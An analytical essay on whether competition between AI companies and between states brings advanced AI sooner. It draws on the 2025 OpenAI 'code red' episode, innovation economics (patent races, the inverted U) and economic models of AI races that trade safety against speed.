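# Does competition between AI companies and between states bring advanced AI sooner?

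## What the claim says and how it could be tested

Many people who follow artificial intelligence think that competition makes it arrive sooner. AI companies compete with one another for customers and staff, the United States competes with China, and on this view each rival pushes the others to spend more, test less and never pause. If they are right, the frontier, meaning the most capable AI systems that exist anywhere at a given time, released or not, is further along today than it would be with less competition. Much of the writing on AI races is about safety rather than timing. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, defines competitive dynamics as developers or "state-like actors" racing to build and deploy AI, which makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. Competition could have that effect even if it did not bring advanced AI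 sooner.

A typical case occurred at the end of 2025. In November, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, a model strong enough to alarm OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. He called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to put off work on autonomous agents and advertising, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). OpenAI released a new model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December, less than a month after the previous one. A press report from the days before, *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 'code red' response to Google is coming next week*, cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI had planned the launch for later in December and moved it forward because of pressure from competitors. Some employees apparently wanted to postpone the release and develop the model further,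 according to IBTimes UK's *Sam Altman's OpenAI Rushes GPT-5.2 to Market After 'Code Red'* (2025). Three years earlier, Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT (Goldman, 2025).

Competition may have brought the release of GPT-5.2 forward by three weeks at most, because the model already existed. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, said the code red had helped with the release but did not explain its date, and that the company had been building the model for many months. Simo had an obvious interest in denying a panic. But OpenAI also said that outside customers had been testing the model for several weeks, which would mean it was complete before Altman wrote his memo, and it named some of those customers, who could have contradicted it. The extra staff and chips for ChatGPT came from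 other OpenAI projects. The episode doesn't establish that GPT-5.2, or any model after it, was built sooner because of Google.

According to *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), a review of the field in the spring of 2026, only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI had managed to spend the billions of dollars a leading model costs. Anthropic makes the Claude models, and xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, now part of SpaceX. The review put OpenAI and Anthropic in the lead, with Google behind, but the lead changes hands quickly. Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax and Xiaomi.

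OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress, and Business Standard reported that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026).

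### The five premises

Spelled out, the claim comes to this:

1. Rivalry raises the total inputs to AI: money, chips and researchers.
2. Rivalry shortens testing and delay before release.
3. Rivalry makes restraint costly, for companies and for states.
4. These effects add to the speed of the frontier and do not merely move effort around.
5. The sum is large beside the other causes of progress.

Competition could bring advanced AI sooner by raising spending, by shortening testing, or by putting companies and states that hold back at a disadvantage. These mechanisms are separate, so the claim could be true even if one or two of them didn't operate. It would be false if competition only shifted effort from one place to another without increasing the total, or if the combined effect were tiny.

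Rivalry doesn't necessarily raise spending. *Power Couple?* (2026) models two AI developers who first choose how capable to make their systems and then set prices. In this model, competition can lower the revenue that each extra step in capability brings in, which gives a developer with a rival less reason to build a more capable system. To test whether this happens in practice, researchers would need to measure spending across the whole industry, because one company's budget can rise when investors move their money from another.

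According to the usual account, given in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), when one company announces a breakthrough, others feel pressure to respond with their own releases and often cut planned safety evaluations short. The effect on timing depends on which dates are meant. The capability timeline consists of the dates when AI systems can first do particular things, even if only in a laboratory. The deployment timeline consists of the dates when companies release those abilities and people start using them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this gap in its model of AI firms, where a capability becomes visible to others, and starts to earn profits and create risk, only after a lag. As with GPT-5.2, cutting an evaluation short brings the release forward but doesn't by itself change when the system first had the capability.

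A good deal of testimony supports the premise about restraint. In the July statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. These employees are well placed to know, but they were also asking the US government to support tools for slowing down, and the claim that companies cannot stop by themselves strengthens that request. They describe race pressure, which is the incentive to move faster that a developer or a state has only because a rival might get there first. A company that would hurry for the revenue even without a rival is not under race pressure.

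It is also unclear whether any of this speeds up progress at the frontier. OpenAI's surge gave the ChatGPT team more people and chips, but these came from other projects and did not raise the company's total. Autonomous agents were among the projects that lost out, so the surge could even have slowed progress at the frontier. On the other side, Amodei concedes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that "being ahead also accelerates the field". This is worth taking seriously because it is an awkward admission for the head of a leading company, but he does not estimate the size of the effect.

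People most often skip the premise about size. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* lists causes of fast AI progress that have little to do with competition. Before ChatGPT, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, which developers could repurpose for AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital, and most office work had already moved to computers. According to the same review, some companies are racing to beat the competition and some are just racing to make money as fast as they can, a motive that a monopolist would also have had. Rivalry is also not the main uncertainty about the years ahead. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, think it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows, keeps its present rate or accelerates dramatically. They cite shortages of data or energy, and AI's own help with AI research, as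 examples of what might decide the outcome.

### Faster than what?

To say that competition brings advanced AI sooner is to compare the actual world with an alternative one. Three alternatives are common: a single developer, a common rule that binds all developers, and no rival state. People sometimes disagree about whether competition speeds up AI only because they are using different alternatives.

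*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare racing labs with labs under a common rule. In the model, going from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months with three racing labs and 27.7 months with two. It takes 69 months under a rule that requires every lab to devote the same share of its computing power to research, with the share set at the level that is best for the labs jointly. Progress is so slow under the rule because a catastrophe at one lab would destroy what all of them stand to gain, and delay gives safety research time to make a catastrophe less likely.

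These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months, and a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then sets the strength of the contest so that racing labs choose full speed. The apparent effect of competition also depends on the choice of rule. If the rule may delay arrival by no more than a year, arrival takes 30 months under the best available rule, and the effect shrinks from 51 months to 12.

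It is uncertain whether having a single developer would bring advanced AI sooner or later. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging all Western efforts to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, into one. The merger would end racing between Western projects, but it would also pool their chips, which could speed up development. China might then speed up in response, and Forethought does not think the net effect is obvious. In Gan's model, by contrast, a lone lab has no rivals and would go at the slow pace of the common rule. Gan's model leaves out the effect of pooling chips because each lab keeps its own computing power however many labs there are, whereas in a real merger the chips would presumably go to the new owner.

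To estimate how fast AI would advance without a rival state, it helps to know how close the rival is. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese models about six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese labs could not follow closely behind, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. A rival that far behind does not advance the frontier much through its own work, so any speedup from China would have to come mostly from American fear of being overtaken.

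Fear of a rival can speed up development even when the rival isn't racing. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the scientists who pressed for an American atomic bomb believed that they were racing Nazi Germany, which decided against a comparable programme in 1942. From 1957 the United States built up its long-range missiles to close a "missile gap", but the Soviet Union decided against a build-up of its own in 1958. In both cases the belief that a rival was racing sped up the American programme. A baseline without the rival therefore differs from a baseline without the belief, and the second could show a large effect where the first shows almost none.

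### Head starts and growth rates

Even with a baseline fixed, "sooner" can mean two things. Competition could give AI a head start, which makes every later milestone arrive earlier by the same amount without changing the rate of progress. It could also cause a growth-rate change, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, so that the time gained keeps growing.

Some simple arithmetic shows how far apart they are. Suppose that the inputs to AI multiply by G every year, and that some milestone needs M times today's inputs. It then arrives after ln(M)/ln(G) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Now let rivalry raise inputs once by a proportion s, after which they go on growing at the old rate from the higher level. The milestone arrives earlier by

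time gained = ln(1 + s) / ln(G)

The gain does not depend on M, so it is the same for near and distant milestones. If the stock of chips doubles every six months, as computing power does in Gan's model, then G = 4 and a one-off doubling of inputs (s = 1) gains half a year. That is a small gain for a doubling, and it lasts only while the industry stays at twice the level it would otherwise have had. A 10% rise gains about 25 days.

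Faster growth saves more time the further away a milestone is. If inputs grow fourfold a year, a milestone that needs 1,000 times today's inputs takes 4.98 years to reach. If they grow fivefold a year, it takes 4.29 years, about eight months less. For a milestone that needs a million times today's inputs, the saving is nearly 17 months. For milestones that need less than roughly 150 times today's inputs, the one-off doubling saves more time. Both growth rates are realistic. *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the increase in the world's AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at 1,000-fold, or about fivefold a year.

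The same formula shows that competition can have sped up AI compared with one baseline and slowed it compared with another, even when nobody disputes the facts. In an invented example, three equal companies compete, and their rivalry has doubled the industry's total inputs. Compared with a common rule that kept each company at half its present size, competition has brought the frontier forward by six months. Compared with a single developer, it has set the frontier back by about three and a half months, because that developer would have half of today's total inputs to itself, or one and a half times what each of the three companies has now.

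This holds only if inputs alone set the pace. Research may run into diminishing returns. In the *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) model, quadrupling the computing power for research only doubles the pace at a given level of capability. Gan uses the same assumption and makes arrival depend on the research accumulated since the start. Halving the share of computing power that goes to research then delays arrival by about four months, from 18 months to 22.1, whereas the simple formula gives a delay of six months. If AI systems do more of the research themselves, the pace will depend on what they can already do as well as on what companies buy.

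*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates how much a lasting change in the growth of computing power might matter. A model's time horizon, as measured by the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would need. The paper forecasts that if the growth rate of computing power halves, the growth rate of the time horizon will halve too. In its illustrative scenario of slowing compute growth, AI that completes one-month tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. Both dates assume that the trend measured up to 2025 continues and that AI does not start improving itself without more chips. Even so, the four-year delay is much larger than the half year gained from a doubling.

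So a test of the claim has to look for changes in slope as well as jumps. The other common measure is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes for each model from its results on many benchmarks. On a chart of the leading score over time, a head start would appear as a step and faster growth as a steeper line, but the chart would not show what caused either. Epoch dates models by public release, as ChinaTalk points out, while OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models in-house for months. If rivalry only made companies release finished models sooner, the chart would still show the frontier advancing faster.

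## What the economics of innovation says about rivalry and speed

Economists have long disagreed about whether competition speeds up innovation. In the 1930s and 1940s, Joseph Schumpeter thought that large firms with market power were often the better innovators. Kenneth Arrow replied in 1962 that a monopolist has less to gain from an invention than a firm in a competitive market. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, surveyed four decades of research and found no general answer. The effect of competition depends on how well inventors can keep others from using their inventions, how uncertain research is, and whether the new product makes the old one obsolete.

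Schumpeter's side of the argument depends on money and scale. Research is risky, most firms pay for it out of their own profits, and a monopolist has more profits to use. A large firm can also apply a discovery to more output. A process that saves $1 per unit is worth $10 million a year to a firm that makes ten million units a year, but only $1 million to a firm that makes one million. Gilbert finds moderate support for the scale argument when the invention is a cheaper way to make something, but little sign that monopoly helps with new products.

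To illustrate Arrow's argument, suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year from its current product, and a new product would earn $150 million but make the old one worthless. The monopolist would gain only $50 million a year by introducing it, because the new profits would replace the old ones. A newcomer with a patent would gain the full $150 million. If development costs the equivalent of $80 million a year, only the newcomer would develop the product. Economists call this the replacement effect. It is weaker when the old product keeps some value, because the monopolist can then sell both.

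Arrow's monopolist has no reason to fear that someone else will make the invention. In 1982 Gilbert and David Newbery analyzed what happens when a monopolist does face that threat. Suppose a monopolist earns $100 million a year and would earn $120 million with an improved product. If a newcomer patents the improvement first, the two compete, and the newcomer earns $60 million while the monopolist earns $30 million. Without the threat of a newcomer, the improvement is worth $20 million a year to the monopolist. The threat raises that to $90 million, the difference between 120 and 30, so $70 million of the monopolist's incentive comes from the risk of losing the race. The newcomer would pay at most $60 million, so the monopolist outbids it.

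This result holds only if the highest spender is almost certain to win. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that if discovery depends on luck as well as money, and the invention makes the old technology obsolete, the monopolist spends less than its challenger. Even a monopolist that spends more may lose. In Gilbert's example, an established firm spends twice as much as each of eight challengers but has only a 20% chance of making the next discovery.

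### Patent races

In the standard model of a patent race, each firm spends an amount x and buys an arrival rate h(x), which is the chance per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that nobody has yet made it. A firm with an arrival rate of 0.25 a year needs four years on average. When N firms work independently, their arrival rates add up, so

expected date of discovery = 1 / (N · h(x))

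If four firms each had a success rate of 0.25 per year, the first success would take one year on average. But each firm's rate may change when rivals enter, and economists disagreed about whether it rises or falls.

In the model of Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, each firm pays its whole research bill at the start. If V is the value of the prize, a the combined arrival rate of all rivals, and r the rate at which the firm discounts future money, then

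expected profit = V · h(x) / (a + h(x) + r) − x

A new rival lowers each firm's chance of winning without lowering the cost of its research, so once at least two firms are racing, each further entrant leads the others to spend less. Loury shows that discovery still comes sooner, because the entrant adds more to the total arrival rate than the others' cuts remove. This result depends on his assumption that the race is stable, meaning that a small increase in one firm's spending causes only a small cut by the rest.

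A year later, Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the cost assumption. Their firms pay a fixed sum F to enter and then x per year until somebody succeeds:

expected profit = (V · h(x) − x) / (a + h(x) + r) − F

In Lee and Wilde's model, a firm pays for research only until someone makes the discovery, so a rival's success takes away the prize but also ends the firm's spending. A firm without rivals can take its time because the opportunity will still be there next year. With rivals, it may lose that opportunity, so it does better to spend heavily while the race is on. Each firm therefore spends more as rivals enter, and discovery comes sooner because there are more firms and each puts in more effort.

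The table shows the results of both models for a prize worth $50 billion, a discount rate of 5% a year, no entry fee, and h(x) = 0.1√x, where x is in billions of dollars.

| Firms | Loury: spending per firm, paid once | Loury: expected wait | Lee and Wilde: spending per firm, per year | Lee and Wilde: expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.0 billion | 5.0 years | $1.3 billion | 8.6 years |
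| 2 | $6.2 billion | 2.0 years | $3.2 billion | 2.8 years |
| 4 | $4.5 billion | 1.2 years | $4.7 billion | 1.2 years |

The first rival saves the most time under either assumption. It saves three years in Loury's model and almost six in Lee and Wilde's, far more than the third and fourth firms save together. It also raises spending per firm, even in Loury's model, where later rivals lower it. So competition can have a large effect compared with a single developer, even if going from two developers to four has a modest one.

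Both models treat the firms' efforts as independent attempts, each of which adds to the chance of success. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz studied what happens when the efforts overlap. In one of their 1980 models, described by Gilbert, several firms can each pay for research that lowers production costs, and none can stop the others from using the same method. As the number of firms grows, the industry spends more in total, but progress slows because each firm spends less and achieves a smaller cost reduction. If four firms each pay $10 billion to learn the same thing, $30 billion is wasted.

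Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, find that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society, whereas competition in selling the current product lowers it.

### Close races and lopsided ones

In these early models, firms decide once how much to spend and don't respond to their rivals' progress. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, let firms adjust their effort as the race goes on. In their main model, the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. One more step can decide the winner when the firms are level, but it hardly changes either firm's odds when one is far ahead. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, find the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches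 up.

If one competitor is far enough ahead, the race may not affect its behavior. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, studied a race without luck and found that the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. The follower sees that it cannot win and doesn't try, so the leader has no need to hurry.

Ulrich Doraszelski showed in 2003 that whether the leader or the follower in a research race spends more depends on how past research affects a firm's present chance of discovery. In his simulations, a firm's accumulated knowledge keeps producing discoveries even if the firm cuts its spending. A leader can then spend less, and a follower may outspend it to catch up. According to Gilbert, the follower always outspends the leader when experience has diminishing returns.

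In the laboratory, people behave more as Harris and Vickers predict. Kassab and Xie (2025) paired participants at random in a simulated patent race and varied who started ahead. Average effort was highest when the two were level, lower for leaders and lowest for followers. These experiments test whether people respond to the incentives in a model, but they can't show whether AI research has the same incentives.

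### Dividing a fixed pool

In these models, more firms usually means more total money, so it helps to hold the total constant. Suppose N firms work independently and split a fixed pool of resources R equally, and one firm with the whole pool would need four years on average. The effect of dividing the pool among four firms depends on the shape of h(x).

| Arrival rate of one firm | Total arrival rate of N firms | Expected wait with four firms |
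|---|---|---|
| h(x) = λ√x | λ√(NR) | 2 years |
| h(x) = λx | λR | 4 years |
| h(x) = λx^1.5 | λR^1.5 / √N | 8 years |

Here λ is a constant that measures how productive research is. With the square root, research has diminishing returns, so a firm with a quarter of the money has half the arrival rate, and four such firms together are twice as fast as one firm with all the money. In the linear case, dividing the money doesn't change the speed of discovery. In the last case, research has increasing returns, so dividing the money slows discovery.

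By the same arithmetic, going from one firm to four in Loury's model raises total spending from $4 billion to $18 billion and makes discovery just over four times as fast. The extra money would roughly double the speed if one firm spent it all, and dividing the money among four separate efforts roughly doubles it again. So even if competition in AI only moved a fixed pool of resources around, it could still bring discoveries sooner if more firms were trying different things.

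The second part disappears if everyone tries the same idea. Under the square-root assumption, four firms that all succeed or fail together are as fast as one firm with a quarter of the pool, and the expected wait rises from four years to eight. Real research lies somewhere between full overlap and none, and *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) calls the two extremes equally unsatisfactory as assumptions. The paper also mentions a claim that by the end of 1947 perhaps 25 organisations could have made a transistor merely from knowing that it was possible. In such a field, second and third teams add little speed.

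A single firm can also pursue many ideas at once, as drug companies do when they test thousands of molecules. *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, by Sah and Stiglitz, describes a market in which the number of projects stays the same however many firms there are, because fewer firms each run more of them. The result needs strong assumptions, including that a second success is worth nothing to a firm that already has one. It also ignores how hard it can be for one organisation to run competing projects. Intel tried to develop two rival microprocessor designs at once and gave one up, and its former chief executive Andrew Grove said that pursuing both had been too difficult.

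Which shape fits the training of frontier models probably depends on the stage. Developers decide how to train a model partly by running many smaller experiments. Diminishing returns seem plausible here, and separate teams may find different things. Gan assumes the square-root shape for research computing power, though he doesn't estimate it from data. The final training run, however, needs a very large cluster of chips. A run that takes three months on the whole pool of chips would take about a year on a quarter of it. Four companies with a quarter each would end up with four similar models, about nine months later than one company using the whole pool would finish one.

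A simple way to combine the two stages is to suppose that a firm has no chance of success until it has spent some minimum m, the price of a competitive training run, and that the square root applies to whatever it spends beyond that. The total arrival rate is then

N · λ√(R/N − m)

Suppose the pool can pay for ten minimum runs. Five firms then progress fastest, about 1.7 times as fast as one. Nine firms are as fast as one, and ten make no progress because each spends its whole share on the minimum run. If the price of a run doubles and the pool stays the same, the best number of firms drops to two or three, and five make no progress. So dividing the pool could have sped up AI when runs were cheap but could slow it down later, unless the pool grows as fast as the price of a run. This example is invented, but studies of other industries have also found thresholds. In the older work that Gilbert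 reviews, research effort tends to rise with firm size up to some point and then level off or decline.

### The inverted U

If too little and too much competition both hurt innovation, a graph of innovation against competition should look like an upside-down U. Several early studies found that shape. Richard Levin and colleagues reported in 1985 that research spending and the rate of new innovations were both highest in industries where the four largest firms had 50 to 60% of the market. Gilbert reports that most of the effect went away when they accounted for how much scope for progress each industry had and how easily its firms could protect inventions.

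The best-known version comes from a 2005 paper by Philippe Aghion, Nicholas Bloom, Richard Blundell, Rachel Griffith and Peter Howitt. They followed listed British companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by counting US patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They used profit margins to measure competition, taking thin margins as a sign of strong competition. Innovation can itself change margins, so they also used policy changes that altered competition from outside, such as the Thatcher government's privatisations and the European single market. Patenting rose with competition up to a point and then fell.

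Their explanation resembles the one for close races. Firms that are level with each other innovate to escape competition, and fiercer competition makes escape more valuable. A firm that has fallen behind gains little from catching up if it would then face fierce competition, so more competition discourages it from innovating. The inverted U was steeper in industries where firms were technologically close.

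Later results are mixed. In 2013 Aamir Hashmi applied similar measures to listed American manufacturers and found that innovation declined slightly as competition increased, with no inverted U. He suggested that American industries might have had fewer firms with similar levels of technology. In a laboratory experiment that Aghion and others published in 2018, competition raised investment by players who were level and lowered it among those behind, which supports the proposed mechanism. Other theories also predict an inverted U. In d'Aspremont, Dos Santos Ferreira and Gérard-Varet (2009), it arises because competition reduces innovators' profits but also rewards them with a larger share of the market. Managers may matter as well. John Hicks wrote in 1935 that "the best of all monopoly profits is a quiet life", and in some models competition makes managers innovate for fear of bankruptcy,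 until it becomes so strong that they have too little to gain.

Even in a good study of this kind, it is hard to separate the effect of competition from that of technological opportunity. Gilbert gives the example of dishwashers. From 1975 to 1985, when three large manufacturers supplied most American kitchens, inventors received about 80 US dishwasher patents a year. By 2004 the number had reached about 300. More manufacturers had entered the market by then, some of them European, but the technology had also changed a great deal and the Europeans had brought their own ideas. Gilbert concludes that we can learn little about competition from these figures. AI presents the same difficulty, because a field that suddenly becomes promising both attracts more competitors and progresses faster.

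### From patents to AI

The replacement effect applies fairly directly to AI. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google had a large search business that a chatbot might displace, and OpenAI had nothing comparable to lose. Either cost assumption could apply to AI developers. A company that builds a data centre pays early and can't get all the money back if it loses, as in Loury's model. But it can use the same data centre to train its next model, so losing one round doesn't waste the whole investment. Salaries and rented chips are closer to the yearly costs in Lee and Wilde's model.

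Patent-race models assume a single prize, which fits AI badly. Several developers sell similar AI systems at the same time, and the one in second place still has customers. A developer that comes second therefore loses less than it would in a patent race, so the pressure to race should be weaker, unless developers or governments believe that some later milestone will settle the contest for good. These older models also leave out a shared risk of disaster, which would give every developer a further reason to slow down.

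AI development also continues after each discovery. In 1985, Reinganum extended her model to a series of inventions, each making the last obsolete, and found that the current leader invests less than each challenger in every round. If rivalry halves the expected wait in every round, it changes the growth rate, but if it halves the wait in only one round, it produces a head start.

Patents matter less in AI than in these economic models, and rivals often match a new capability within months. Gilbert finds that competition generally strengthens the incentive to innovate where inventors have exclusive rights, but generally weakens it where rivals can invent and use the same thing independently. An inventor without a patent can still profit from a lead until rivals catch up. If being ahead brings a developer an extra $10 billion a year, a six-month lead is worth about $5 billion and a three-month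 lead about $2.5 billion.

But fast imitation also keeps competitors close together, which should make all of them work harder, by Harris and Vickers' reasoning. Participants in Kassab and Xie's experiment did invest significantly more in the round after some of their rival's knowledge had spilled over to them. Whether imitation speeds up AI on balance therefore depends on how much a developer can still earn from a short lead, and on whether those behind can keep up without doing the expensive research themselves.

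## Economic models of a race between AI developers

Economic models of AI races add a danger that ordinary patent races lack. If hasty development causes a disaster, such as the loss of control over an AI system, every developer loses what it stood to gain, including the careful ones. Each developer therefore bears only part of the harm its own haste causes. Suppose three companies each have $1 trillion at stake, and one can take a shortcut that raises the chance of disaster by one percentage point. The expected loss is $30 billion, but only $10 billion falls on the company that takes the shortcut. That company will take the shortcut if it is worth more than $10 billion to it, even though the three companies together would want it to refuse unless the shortcut is worth at least $30 billion.

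### Trading safety for speed

The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. In its model, as described in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s. Safety slows the team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the AI, which works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

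Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams can make a disaster more likely. For example, when teams know one another's capabilities and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, a team that is behind has nothing to lose by dropping safety altogether. The leader can then take only as many precautions as its lead allows. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1, going from two teams to five cuts the average lead over the runner-up from 1/3 to 1/6 and raises the average chance of disaster from 67% to 83%.

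The model has no dates, but performance can stand in for speed. By the same arithmetic, the winner's average performance rises from 0.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five. Half of the increase comes from lower safety, and half comes from the best of five teams usually being more capable than the best of two, which would be true even if AI were harmless.

More surprisingly, when rivalry is strong enough, the risk rises as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities, because a team that discovers a close rival will cut back on safety to stay ahead.

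Emery and colleagues found that whether public knowledge of developers' capabilities makes a race more dangerous depends on how decisive a small lead is. In their model, two developers compete and better performance only improves the odds of winning, whereas in the original model the slightest advantage guarantees victory. Publishing capabilities leads developers that are far apart to compete less, but it leads developers that are close together to cut corners on safety. If a small lead nearly settles the race, the second effect outweighs the first, and public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge. If luck plays a larger part, public knowledge is often safer.

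In the paper's model, the losers' AI systems can also cause harm. The danger grows as a larger share of it depends on the losers, partly because losers have usually neglected safety the most and partly because each developer can leave safety to the others. The paper is a preliminary draft, and the developers in its model choose their safety levels only once, so they can't respond as the race unfolds.

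### A fixed pool of resources

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

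A simpler example than the authors' own model shows why. N firms have equal budgets, and each puts a share v into speed and the rest into safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the industry's spending on speed, and its AI is safe with probability 1 − v. If firms value only a safe victory, each chooses

v = (N − 1) / (2N − 1)

The industry's spending on speed comes to 33% with two firms, 40% with three and 43% with four. Adding a third firm therefore raises this spending by a fifth, while adding a fourth raises it by only 7%. A firm with few rivals gains less from extra speed because it already has a good chance of winning.

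In this example, dividing the pool wastes nothing. If each firm has to pay for its own large training run, as in the earlier example with a minimum price of entry, the duplicated spending could cancel the gain in speed.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn also find a critical market size above which firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain from achieving AGI. An example shows how racing at an expected loss can be rational. Suppose that safe AGI is worth $100 billion to the winner, that a disaster costs every firm $150 billion, and that the chance of disaster is 50%. Achieving AGI then has an expected value of minus $25 billion, so a lone firm would not try. But if a rival will build AGI anyway, a firm that stays out expects to lose $75 billion, while one that joins and wins half the time expects to lose $50 billion. In an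 account by UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the authors work, Dziuda says such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

This reasoning fails if a firm's withdrawal would make its rivals much slower or safer. According to UChicago Harris, the model also allows for this. If one firm can convincingly commit to slower development, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off.

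In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings the expected arrival of AGI forward. If rivalry attracts new money as well as dividing existing money among firms, it would therefore speed up AGI in two ways. The extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, but they make it more dangerous when the market is larger than the critical size.

### Three labs and a common rule

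In Gan's model of the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists, described earlier, three racing labs take 18 months to cover that stretch, while labs under a common rule take 69. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half of the industry's final value. Arriving a year earlier multiplies a lab's odds of winning the prize against a rival by 2.5.

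Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay, and of safety research, reduces the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period. With N labs, each will accept another month only if

V ≥ N·r + κ(N − 1)π

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how strongly the contest rewards early arrival, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. The factor N multiplies r because a lab with N − 1 equal rivals bears only 1/N of the loss that its speed causes. Under a common rule, all labs slow down together, so no lab's odds of winning change and the condition is V ≥ r. With Gan's values (r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075, π = 0.5), three racing labs accept a month's delay only if it cuts the hazard by at least 8.3%, whereas under a common rule they accept it if the cut is at least 0.25%.

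Labs race because they compete for the prize and because each ignores the part of the hazard that falls on others. Gan works out what happens when he removes either or both of these forces.

| Forces at work | Smallest V that justifies a month's delay | Computing power spent on research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest and ignored hazard (racing) | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
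| Ignored hazard only | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Contest only | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Neither (common rule) | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 37 months come from applying Gan's formula for arrival dates to his research share. The rest are his own figures.

In Gan's model, going from racing to the common rule cuts the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Ending the contest accounts for 63 of those points, or 91%, if it comes first, but only 39% of the cut if each lab is first made to count all the hazard it causes. The order matters because a lab that counts a third of the danger acts as if every gain from speed, including the prize, were three times as large. The two forces multiply each other, so there is no single correct way to divide the result between them. Gan also gives the average of the two orders, 65%. The order makes less difference to the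 dates, with ending the contest accounting for about 37 of the 51 months if it comes first and 32 if it comes second.

Arrival is much less sensitive than the research share. If x is the percentage of computing power that goes to research and T is the number of months, Gan's formula becomes

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) · (2^1.5 − 1)

This is why halving the research share from 50% to 25% adds only the four months mentioned earlier. Because of the square root, the cut slows progress at a given capability by only 29%, and a lab that reaches that capability later also has more chips by then. For the same reasons, the common rule cuts the research share more than 800-fold but makes the period less than four times as long.

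After 69 months, the labs would have nearly 3,000 times as much computing power as at the start and would be using 0.06% of it for research. That growth would probably be hard to fund, since customers would have to buy almost all of the output of AI that had barely improved for years. If investment also slowed, the common rule would delay AI by more than the 51 months.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes the speed of the race. Gan chooses κ so that racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research and take 18 months, so the model would have produced an 18-month race however strong the real contest was. It illustrates how a prize and a shared danger could produce such a race, but it doesn't measure the race between actual companies. If the contest were half as sensitive to arrival dates, racing would take 29.4 months.

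The effect of racing also depends on the assumed danger. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. Under the common rule, the labs would then spend 0.72% of their computing power on research, which by his formula means about 48 months. The effect falls from 51 months to 30. If the chance of catastrophe is below about 12%, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, but the surveys don't assume full-speed development, which would presumably raise the figure.

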